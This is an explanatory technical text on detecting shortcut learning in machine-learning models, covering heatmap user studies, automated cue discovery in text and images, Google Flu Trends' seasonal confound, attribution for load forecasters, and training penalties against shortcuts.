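Heatmaps are much less useful to a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular cue. Two user studies, from 2020 and 2022, found that people often fail to reject a model with a shortcut even when they can see its heatmaps. One reason is that many pictures don't contain the cue, so their heatmaps look ordinary. Three methods from August 2026 rely less on visual inspection. They use software to propose cues, group the pictures or pick out odd predictions, and then test the suspicion by editing the inputs.

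### Testers who went by the predictions

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the model for sale. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture.

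A normal model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, respectively. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1. Testers also rejected a model with partly reset weights and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. In all three cases, they mostly cited the model's wrong predictions as their reason and rarely cited the heatmaps.

The fifth model relied on the background as a shortcut. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but individual ratings varied widely and some testers recommended it. Most of them had noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they didn't consider this a good enough reason to reject the model.

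In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could sort skies from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. Most of the 15 attribution methods gave high scores to the background, so the heatmaps themselves were not the main problem.

Judging a model by its predictions is a poor way to find shortcuts, because ordinary test images seldom expose them. Adebayo and colleagues caution that using dog breeds may have encouraged testers to do this, since many people can check a breed for themselves. It's unclear what testers would do with images they can't read, such as X-rays.

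### Tags, stripes and blur

In the second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues look at shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether she could discover this from explanations.

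To test this, the researchers planted cues in hand X-rays (where the task was to estimate bone maturity), knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue was a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always went with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

They needed proof that a model had learned the cue, so they defined a spurious score. Take pictures that don't contain cue $c$ and that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class $j$. Add the cue to each and count how many the model now assigns to $j$:

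$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big[\,f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big].$$

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays moved 180 of them to "pre-puberty" (invented numbers), the score would be 0.9. The study called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The test intervenes on the input, so whoever runs it has to know which cue to add.

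The researchers then compared heatmaps using three measures based on structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

- The **known signal measure** compares the spurious model's heatmap for a picture with the cue to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. High is good.
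- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the spurious and normal models' heatmaps for pictures without the cue. A high value means that the faulty model's heatmaps look like a healthy model's, so they are unlikely to alert anyone.
- The **false alarm measure** compares the two models' heatmaps for pictures with the cue. A high value means that a healthy model can look faulty.

These are the averages for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

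| Method | Known signal (tag) | Known signal (blur) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps were reasonably good at highlighting a tag that the model relied on, but poor at showing a blurred background. They also highlighted tags that the model ignored. In the dog pictures, the normal model's gradient heatmaps matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). This fits Clark and colleagues' later finding that heatmaps favour striking features whether or not they are informative.

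The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue, but three of the four values for the tag are below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their scale. So the faulty model's heatmaps differed from the normal model's, even on pictures without a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also evaluates methods by comparing models with and without a shortcut, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But the engineer in the example has no normal model to compare hers with, and a faulty model's heatmap can differ from a normal model's without looking wrong.

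### Why inspection fails when the cue is unknown

To discover the tag from heatmaps, the engineer will probably have to look at an X-ray that contains it, ask for the heatmap of the class that goes with it, and notice that the tag gets the highest scores. She is unlikely to notice a problem from untagged X-rays, because they have no tag to highlight. Their heatmaps still highlight other regions, and if those are the finger joints and the wrist, the model appears to have learned some anatomy.

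The first route depends partly on luck. If 2% of the pictures have a tag, a developer who inspects 20 random heatmaps has a one-in-three chance of seeing a tagged picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so 20 horse heatmaps would almost certainly have included one. Clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy makes it practical to examine a whole class. A blurred background is harder to find. Even a perfect heatmap could only show that the background matters, and the developer would have to guess which of its properties the model uses.

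Other kinds of explanation have the same difficulty. TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers gave it those cues as concepts to test. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. They also tried the segmentation step of a method that finds concepts automatically. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. A third approach, which ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction, exposed the tag only if the user started from a tagged picture.

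A picture the model got wrong may be a better place to start. In the planted-patch experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the training pictures that most influenced a mistake were sheep with the patch. This narrows the search to a few pictures that have something in common, but it works only if the shortcut causes a visible error in the test set.

### The blinded study

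Adebayo and colleagues then gave the task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told half the groups, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

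| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of all the blind and informed groups, only the informed group with TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model. The explanations helped somewhat, since every group that had one gave the spurious model a lower median rating than the control group did. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and a company that wants to sell its model could easily accept it. The informed control group gave the spurious model a 4, so the warning about shortcuts didn't help people who could see only predictions.

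Explanations can also do harm. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which "trust junk" in explanations could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Participants saw explanations with three levels of trust junk.

### Proposing and testing cues in text

In text, software can do much of the work of guessing possible shortcuts, because many cues are easy to write as rules. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to generate possible shortcuts and then tests each one on the classifier. In the main example, the classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers for this task are known to favor "entailment" when the sentences share many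 words and "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation.

The language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One pattern might be "the hypothesis contains *never*, *no* or *not*". For this task it produced 625 proposals, of which 172 remained after the system removed duplicates and broken code. The system kept patterns that were associated with a particular label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, and selected the top ten.

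All this describes only the data. The next step is to examine the classifier's behaviour on examples where the cue is present but the true label is not the one the cue suggests. For example, the premise "The shop opens at nine every day" supports the hypothesis "The shop never opens before nine", but a classifier that relies on *never* might answer "contradiction". If we tested it only on true contradictions containing *never*, we couldn't tell whether it was right because of the word or because it had understood the sentences.

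The system compares how often the classifier wrongly gives the cue's label in this group with how often it gives that label when the cue is absent. If the rates are $r_1$ and $r_0$, the group sizes are $n_1$ and $n_0$, and $p$ is the rate in both groups together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier answers "contradiction" for 24 of 100 non-contradictory pairs that contain *never* and for 40 of 400 that don't. The rates are 0.24 and 0.10, and the combined rate is 64/500 = 0.128. The denominator is 0.037, so $z$ is about 3.7. If the word made no difference, a value this high would have a probability of about 0.0001, far below the system's threshold of 0.01. With a quarter of the data (6 of 25 against 10 of 100), the rates would be the same, but $z$ would be only 1.9 and the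 probability about 0.03, so the cue would fail the test.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the cue, because pairs with *never* may be confusing for some other reason. So GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove the cue while keeping the label. For example, "The shop never opens on Mondays" can become "The shop stays closed on Mondays", which still contradicts the premise. If the classifier is less sure of the contradiction after the rewrite, it was probably relying on the negation. The pattern's own code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. The system confirms a cue if the probability of its label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

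Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two older language models they had trained for the task. All ten cues passed the screening for both models, but the rewrites confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15 points, and removing a negation lowered its probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. A full run of proposals and rewrites cost less than $10.

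The tenth cue was a premise with a word like *always* and a hypothesis with a word like *never*. It had the strongest association with its label. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, as the researchers argue, but this cue is weak evidence for that. The probability fell by 7.4 points on average, well over the 3-point minimum, and the cue failed the test because there were only 27 usable rewrites. The researchers estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. The three cues that BERT used but RoBERTa apparently did not are better evidence.

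A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that 94 kept the right label. When several cues occur together, the system removes them all at once, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one cue.

The results also depend on what people count as a shortcut. In film reviews, the system found words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that correlated strongly with the label, but rewrites that removed them hardly changed the output, perhaps because they replaced one negative word with another. In online comments, the system confirmed that two toxicity classifiers relied on mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, which is a serious fault. It also confirmed that they relied on words like "idiot" and "stupid", which seem like fair evidence of a toxic comment, so a person still has to go through the list.

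*UNMASK* assumes that someone can express the cue as a rule about the text, that the language model will propose that rule, and that enough examples contain the cue. It can't detect when a classifier relies on topic or writing style.

### Several shortcuts in one image collection

Such rules don't work well for images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) instead start from a variable that might be behind a shortcut, such as the patient's sex or the hospital, and look for where it shows up in the image. A model may pick up the variable from different parts of different images, and averaging over the whole dataset can hide that.

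Their method needs three models. One is the model under suspicion. Another does the same task but trained on data in which the variable was about equally common in each class, and the third predicts the variable itself. For each picture, the software divides the three heatmaps into the same grid and ranks the cells by attribution. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the lists of ranks for the suspected model, the variable model and the balanced model. The software uses $w$ to predict $u$ and $v$ by linear regression, and correlates what is left over:

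$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(u - \hat u(w),\; v - \hat v(w)\big).$$

A high $\rho$ means that, beyond what the task explains, the suspected model favours the same cells as the model that predicts, say, sex. Each cell's contribution to the correlation gives a shortcut map for that picture. Repeating the calculation with the roles of the other two models swapped gives a task map. The software then groups pictures with similar pairs of maps, and a person inspects a few from each group.

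The researchers tested this on five datasets with a strong correlation built into the training data. In chest X-rays where sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs, the shortcut maps centred on the shadow of the breast or on areas below the lungs, while the task maps centred on the lungs. The groups also helped to find errors. In one group of portraits from a task of recognising blond hair, nine of the ten most typical pictures were of men, and the model misclassified nine of the ten. When the researchers used some of the pictures to estimate each group's error rate and ranked the remaining pictures by their group's rate, the riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

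Intervention tests gave mixed support for the maps. Covering the task regions usually hurt performance more than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut regions should make a model fairer, and in one chest X-ray model it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 41 points to about 30. But it widened the gap by 7 points for a bird classifier, and for tumour slides it both widened the gap and lowered accuracy. Differences in staining or scanner affect the whole slide, so there may be no region to cover. The maps also need careful reading, because a cell can score highly when both models rank it unusually low.

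The method reveals what the shortcut looks like, but the developer must already have named and labelled the variable and be able to assemble balanced data to train the other two models. Achara and colleagues suggest first using software that searches for subsets with many errors, then testing the variables those subsets have in common.

### Flagging predictions that lean unusually on image or text

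Some classifiers take a picture and a text together, such as an X-ray and a report. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in these classifiers without naming a cue or a variable. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, measures how much each prediction depends on the picture and on the text, and flags predictions with an unusual balance.

The software searches for a small edit to the picture and the text that changes the prediction. It then restores the original picture alone, the original text alone, and both, and records the score for the original answer each time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the score is −2 with both edited, 3 with only the picture restored, −1.5 with only the text restored, and 4 with both restored. The picture contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 and the text −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. Adding these to the starting score of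 −2 gives 3.5, so the remaining 0.5 of the original score of 4 comes from the combination of picture and text.

The software compares these three numbers with those of a reference group of 100 or 200 inputs and flags a prediction if its numbers are far enough from the group's. A threshold of 0.10 means roughly that a flagged prediction is as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the group.

The researchers planted a small corner marker in 2% of a set of handwritten digits and a line of text that revealed the answer in another 2%. They also put a hospital marker on 6% of a set of chest X-rays with reports, and every marked X-ray had the label "abnormal". They then evaluated cases where the classifier followed the cue despite the other evidence. The table gives the percentage of predictions the method flagged. In the rows without a cue, these flags are false alarms.

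| Data and cue | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no cue | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Digits, corner marker | 86.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits, line of text | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| X-rays, no cue | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

The chest X-ray classifier normally relied mostly on the report, which received 72% of the attribution on average. When the hospital marker was present, the image received 78%, so these cases were easy to spot. The edits then helped identify the cue. Removing the marker from one image of a digit changed the answer from 0 to the correct 7.

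These rates come from small samples, with at most 15 digits or 10 X-ray studies in each row and three runs of the method on each. When there are no false alarms among 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, and when there are none among 10, as high as about 26%. An existing method, InterSHAP, separated the shortcut cases from the others almost as well. The new method's main advantage is that its edits show where the cue is. Each explanation takes about a minute on one graphics processor, so the method is better suited to audits than to live monitoring.

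Counterfactual modality attribution assumes that the shortcut is rare and that it changes how much the model relies on the picture relative to the text. If most abnormal X-rays had the marker, relying on it would look normal. A marker that replaced other evidence in the picture might not change the balance much. *UNMASK*, by contrast, has trouble with rare cues because its tests need enough examples.

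None of the three methods would be a natural choice for finding the 2022 study's blurred backgrounds in an image-only classifier. A developer may have the best chance of catching such a cue if it correlates with something the hospital has recorded, such as the scanner or the ward. The developer could then check whether accuracy differs between scanners before looking at any heatmaps.

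## Google Flu Trends and forecasters that learn the season

If a dataset includes dates, a model can use the time of year as a shortcut. Flu, electricity use and satellite images of the ground all follow the seasons, so a model can often predict them fairly well without learning much else. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, a service that began estimating flu activity in the United States from Google searches in 2008. It missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Nobody had run an attribution tool on it, and a sensible-looking list of the search queries behind the estimates served as the explanation.

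### Forty-five queries out of 50 million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms, but the figures come out one to two weeks late. Google's engineers wanted to estimate the current figure, so they took the 50 million most common search queries and checked separately how well each one's weekly frequency matched the CDC's percentages. They had 128 weeks of percentages for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points.

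The engineers ranked the queries by their average correlation across the regions and tried adding up the top few, then the top few more. The sum of the top 45 gave the best fit on held-out weeks. The final model had a single input $Q$, the share of all searches that matched one of these 45 queries, and used it to estimate the share of visits $I$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(I) = \alpha \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

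Here $\alpha$ is a coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Searches about high school basketball also made the top 100, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a critique from 2014, describes the developers as weeding out such terms. But in Google's own paper, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, the basketball queries rank below the 45 that the model used, and the paper doesn't mention anyone removing them by hand. The engineers based the cut-off on the model's fit, which dropped steeply when they added query 81, "oscar nominations".

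This safeguard was weak because it excluded only the seasonal queries that made the fit worse. A seasonal query that matched the CDC's figures well enough would have stayed in, and with 50 million candidates, some were bound to match. The 1,152 data points also contain less information than 1,152 independent points would, because they cover only four winters, which all nine regions shared. The CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season, so the training data included no summers.

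*The Parable of Google Flu* calls the original Google Flu Trends model "part flu detector, part winter detector". The H1N1 pandemic of 2009 arrived out of season, and according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the model did not detect the first wave in the United States. It did better on the second wave, after Google had recalibrated it. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) dates the new version to September 2009 and notes that it used data from the start of the pandemic.

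The second famous failure probably had a different cause. In the winter of 2012–13, the service placed the flu peak three weeks late and at one point estimated more than double the CDC's percentage. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The main suspected cause in the 2014 critique is a set of changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches, such as flu treatments, and to list possible diagnoses for symptoms like a fever. Such changes can increase flu searches even when flu itself has not increased. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tools for tracking outbreaks.

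Attribution probably wouldn't have helped much. The model had one input, so every method would have attributed the whole prediction to $Q$. Separate scores for the 45 queries would have shown which ones mattered most. But people search for cold and flu symptoms every winter, whichever virus they have, so the scores wouldn't have shown whether a query followed the flu or the cold weather. Outsiders couldn't check the queries because Google never published the full list, one of the objections in the 2014 critique.

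### Three models that fit the same winters

Suppose instead that the season and the virus are separate inputs. Let $S$ be 1 in winter and 0 in summer, and let $V$ be 1 when the flu virus is circulating. The number of doctor visits per thousand with flu-like symptoms is

$$y = 10S + 5V,$$

where the 10 comes from other winter illnesses and the 5 from flu. In the training data, flu circulates every winter and never in summer, so $V$ always equals $S$. The model $f = 15S$ then fits perfectly, but so do two others. The table gives their SHAP values for a winter week, with background data that is half winter and half summer and with absent features filled in independently.

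| Model | Score for $S$ | Score for $V$ | Summer outbreak (truth: 5) | Winter without flu (truth: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15S$ | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| $10S + 5V$ | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| $15V$ | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Attribution can distinguish these models before any summer outbreak has happened, which no accuracy test on ordinary years can do. For $f = 15S$, all the attribution goes to the season. During the outbreak, $S$ gets −7.5 and $V$ gets zero, which shows the developer that the model's output does not depend on the virus.

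But a developer who chose the model that gives the virus the most credit would pick $15V$, which overestimates the summer outbreak by 10, while the purely seasonal model underestimates it by 5. The developer can tell from the scores which model they have, but to tell which model is right, they need data in which winter and flu don't coincide, or outside knowledge about how many winter visits have other causes.

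The result also depends on how the software fills in absent features. If it uses values consistent with the known features, then knowing that $V = 1$ implies $S = 1$, and the model $15S$ gets a score of 3.75 for each feature, so half of its reliance on the season appears as reliance on the virus.

### What load forecasters take from the calendar

Grid operators need forecasts of load, the total power that customers draw, which has strong daily, weekly and yearly patterns. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) examined two forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. Both are foundation models, meaning they were trained in advance on large and varied data and so can forecast a new series without further training.

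These models accept histories of different lengths and different sets of extra columns, so the software can leave a feature out instead of filling it with values copied from background data. The researchers grouped the inputs into four stretches of past load and three columns: a holiday marker (which also covers Sundays), temperature and sunlight. These seven groups have $2^7 = 128$ subsets, few enough to run them all and compute exact Shapley values for the groups. That took about five seconds per forecast with Chronos-2 and six minutes with TabPFN-TS.

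The table gives each group's share of the absolute SHAP values over a year of day-ahead forecasts for the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

| Input group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Load 2 to 7 days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load 2 to 4 weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Earlier load | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holiday marker | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
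| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The scores for individual days suggest that Chronos-2 infers the weekly pattern from past load. The holiday marker hardly affected its forecasts for ordinary Sundays and Mondays, while TabPFN-TS used the marker to lower its forecast on Sundays and raise it again on Mondays. Past load already reflects the time of the week and year, so a low score for a calendar column is poor evidence that a model doesn't account for them.

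Inputs with a small share of the attribution can also matter a lot for accuracy. The three extra columns together get 11% of the attribution in Chronos-2, yet without them its mean absolute error rises from 156 to 214 megawatts. They contribute mainly on unusual days, which averaging over a year hides. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, separated holidays from other days for four forecasters and nine datasets, including energy, traffic and water use. With the two calendar encodings they analysed, the calendar received 20–34% of the attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days.

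The scores can help explain errors on individual days. For example, Chronos-2 underestimated the load on 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period. The holiday marker correctly pushed the forecast up, but the low load on the previous day, a public holiday, pulled it down. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues suggest adding columns for school holidays and long weekends.

Kreusel and colleagues found a clearer fault in a forecaster called TiRex-2. They gave it one column with the typical value for each hour and weekday, and another with the typical value for each hour on holidays and non-holidays. For a holiday in a traffic dataset, the contributions of the two columns nearly cancelled, so the forecast was much too high. The other three forecasters gave the holiday column more weight and lowered their forecasts. When the researchers combined this information into one column that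 treated holidays as Sundays, TiRex-2's average holiday error across the nine datasets fell from 2.10 to 1.23, which supports this explanation of the fault. The error scale is based on the error of repeating last week's values.

### SHAPformer and a test with known contributions

When a forecaster can't run with inputs missing, the usual permutation explainer fills in each missing value separately from background data. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a temperature of 30°C in winter or a Monday midnight followed by Friday noon (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

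Their alternative, SHAPformer, is a forecaster trained to cope with missing inputs. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that weights each part of its input using a mechanism called attention. For each training example, every input group has a 50% chance of being hidden by having its attention weight set to zero. The finished model can forecast from any subset of the groups, so computing a Shapley value only requires running it on all the subsets. Real load data has 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days and six for the calendar and weather columns, which makes 8,192 subsets.

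To check whether the scores are correct, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, 2026) generated artificial load data with daily, weekly and yearly patterns, holidays and two columns of pure noise. They knew the formula behind the data, so they could apply SHAP to the formula itself and use the result as the correct answer. They compared SHAPformer's scores with those that existing methods gave for an ordinary transformer.

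| Method | Average error in a feature's share of importance (percentage points) | Average error in scores for single forecasts | Time per explanation on real load data (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 | 0.6 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 | 3.5 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 | 484 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 | 137 |

WindowSHAP also groups the inputs, but it fills in the absent groups from background data. Grouping accounts for much of the gain in speed, but SHAPformer takes longer to train than an ordinary transformer and forecasts about as accurately.

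The accuracy comparison in the table is less decisive than it looks, because the methods explain different models. The correct answers also depend on which features reveal each other. For example, a sequence of weekdays reveals the time of day, because the weekday changes at midnight. An ordinary transformer may rely on only one of two such features, and a faithful explanation of that transformer would then be marked wrong. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations of models with other dependencies would differ from their answers. SHAPformer's scores resemble those produced by the consistent way of filling in absent features, which split the credit for $15S$ equally between season and virus. Such scores are useful for learning about the data, but they can make a seasonal shortcut harder to spot.

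SHAPformer did worst on the month, the feature that matters most for such a search. It underestimated the month's importance, probably because the month's effect in the artificial data was small, about the size of the noise. A low score for the month in a real forecaster could be an underestimate too.

On real load data from 2015 to 2019, SHAPformer's scores ranked past load first, then the day of the week and the hour. For an ordinary transformer, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP attributed much less to past load and more to the hour and the day. The two models had almost the same forecast error, 266 and 263 megawatts. They may have learned to rely on different features, but the attribution methods also differed, so the comparison can't show whether they did.

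### Telling a legitimate season from a shortcut

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues consider it reasonable for a load forecaster to rely on either the calendar or past load. People use more electricity in winter and less at Christmas, and they will probably do so next year. In SHAPformer, the month raised forecasts in the winter months except December, and the holiday column raised the forecast for a late-December week without holidays. The model had apparently learned to forecast low load in December by default and to adjust upward for ordinary working weeks. This is an odd way to represent the Christmas break, but it produces sensible forecasts.

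A model's reliance on the season is a shortcut when the link between season and target may break once the model is in use. Flu Trends had to detect unusual outbreaks, so a model that could only predict usual winters was of little value for that, however well it fitted the data. Three tests can help to distinguish such a shortcut from legitimate reliance on the season.

**Off-season hold-outs** test the model on times of year that it did not train on, or on years when the target behaved unusually. Google's 42 validation weeks ran from March 2007 to May 2008 and contained another ordinary flu season, so testing on them could not show whether the model was detecting flu or just winter.

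Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*. They trained networks to mark buildings in satellite images of the area around Warsaw. For each month, they selected the best model trained on a single image from that month, then tested all 12 models on images from every month. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and real buildings share divided by the total area they cover together.

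The model trained on the December image had an IoU of 0.42 on a validation area, among the best of the 12. On test areas it scored 0.17 for December images, 0.19 for January and between 0.09 and 0.13 for almost all the other months. Models trained on images from May to August scored between 0.39 and 0.44 on any image from those four months. The December training image had snow on the ground, and the researchers think the snow made buildings stand out, so the model failed where the snow was missing or different. That is plausible, but December images also have long shadows and bare trees. Comparing snowy and snow-free images from the same weeks would help separate these causes.

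For winter models, Romaszewski and colleagues suggest training on a composite of several images or combining models from different dates. In summer, a single model trained on four images, one from each month from May to August, did about as well as the monthly models. Poor transfer doesn't always mean a model has learned a shortcut. Some months are harder, and even models tested on the month they were trained on did worse in winter.

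**A calendar-only baseline** predicts the target from the date alone. If it does as well as the full model, the other inputs add little under ordinary conditions, and the test data can't show whether the full model has learned anything beyond the season. In the three-model example, the calendar-only model is $15S$, and the developer would learn from its perfect score that the data can't separate season from virus.

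Kreusel and colleagues used a calendar baseline that forecasts the average past value for the same hour and weekday and treats holidays as Sundays. Its error over all days was 1.11, against 0.63 for the best foundation model, so that model had learned more than the calendar. On holidays, however, the baseline's error was 1.54, lower than the 2.12 to 2.82 of the four foundation models when they had no calendar columns.

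For flu, an even stronger baseline uses the latest available CDC figures as well as the time of year. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that this baseline had a mean absolute error of 0.311 in the later years, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches added useful information. Yang, Santillana and Kou later built a flu tracker that combines past figures with searches, described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*.

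**Deseasonalising the target** removes the usual seasonal pattern before the developer scores the model. For each week of the year, the developer averages the target over the other years and subtracts that average from this year's value. The remainder, called the anomaly, measures how unusual the week was. The developer does the same for the predictions and checks whether the two sets of anomalies are correlated.

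Testing a model on anomalies, the departures from the seasonal average, can change how good it looks. Suppose the seasonal part of a target has a standard deviation of 3 and the unpredictable remainder has a standard deviation of 1. A model that repeats the seasonal average every year has a correlation of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with the target, but its anomalies are all zero, so it can't warn anyone of a bad winter. A high correlation like Flu Trends' 0.97 therefore doesn't show how much of the success came from the ordinary rise and fall of a flu season. This test requires enough years to estimate the usual pattern, and four winters is very few.

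A developer can also change the calendar inputs directly, as in other intervention tests. Marking an ordinary Wednesday as a holiday produces a believable case. Changing January to July produces an unrealistic one if the snow and heating load stay the same, so it is safer to shift the month slightly or change the weather too.

### Penalising attribution to marked time steps

If the season, or another pattern in time, does turn out to be a shortcut, the developer can try to train the model out of it. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, do this with a penalty on attributions, an approach that other researchers had already used for images. A person marks the parts of the input that the model should not rely on. During training, the software computes a variant of integrated gradients for every time step, averaging over the forecast hours if the model makes several predictions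 at once, and adds a penalty wherever a marked step gets a high score:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{D} \sum_{x} \sum_{t} \big(a_t(x)\, e_t(x)\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $D$ is the number of training series, $e_t(x)$ is the attribution to step $t$, $a_t(x)$ is 1 for a marked step and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Some shortcuts, such as a constant hum in a recording, affect every time step. For these, the software applies a Fourier transform to the attributions, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. The person then marks frequencies instead of time steps.

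The most realistic test used sensor data from a factory press that makes metal parts. The model had to detect defective runs, but in the training data normal and defective runs were always at different speeds, so it could use speed as a shortcut. An expert identified the parts of the sensor curve that vary with speed. On test data where the shortcut didn't work, the network averaged 66% accuracy when trained with no penalty. Marking two regions for the penalty raised this to 78%, but the attributions then showed the model relying on other speed-dependent regions. With four regions marked, accuracy reached 82%. A network trained on data with matched speeds reached 95%, so better data would have helped more than the penalty.

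Kraus and colleagues also planted shortcuts. In one test, they altered every second training example by copying the values the forecaster had to predict into the start of its input. Three forecasters trained this way on an energy dataset had mean squared errors of 0.94 to 1.19 on test data without the shortcut. The penalty reduced the errors to between 0.45 and 0.58, still about twice the error of models trained without the shortcut.

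Marking only one of several shortcuts may achieve little. In a sleep dataset with one shortcut planted in time and another in frequency, accuracy was 10% without a penalty. It was 24% with a penalty on the marked time steps alone, 4% with a penalty on the frequency alone, and 48% with both, compared with 62% for the clean model. However, marking just 5% of the examples was enough for a large improvement in tests on two datasets, and misplacing 10% of the marks did little harm.

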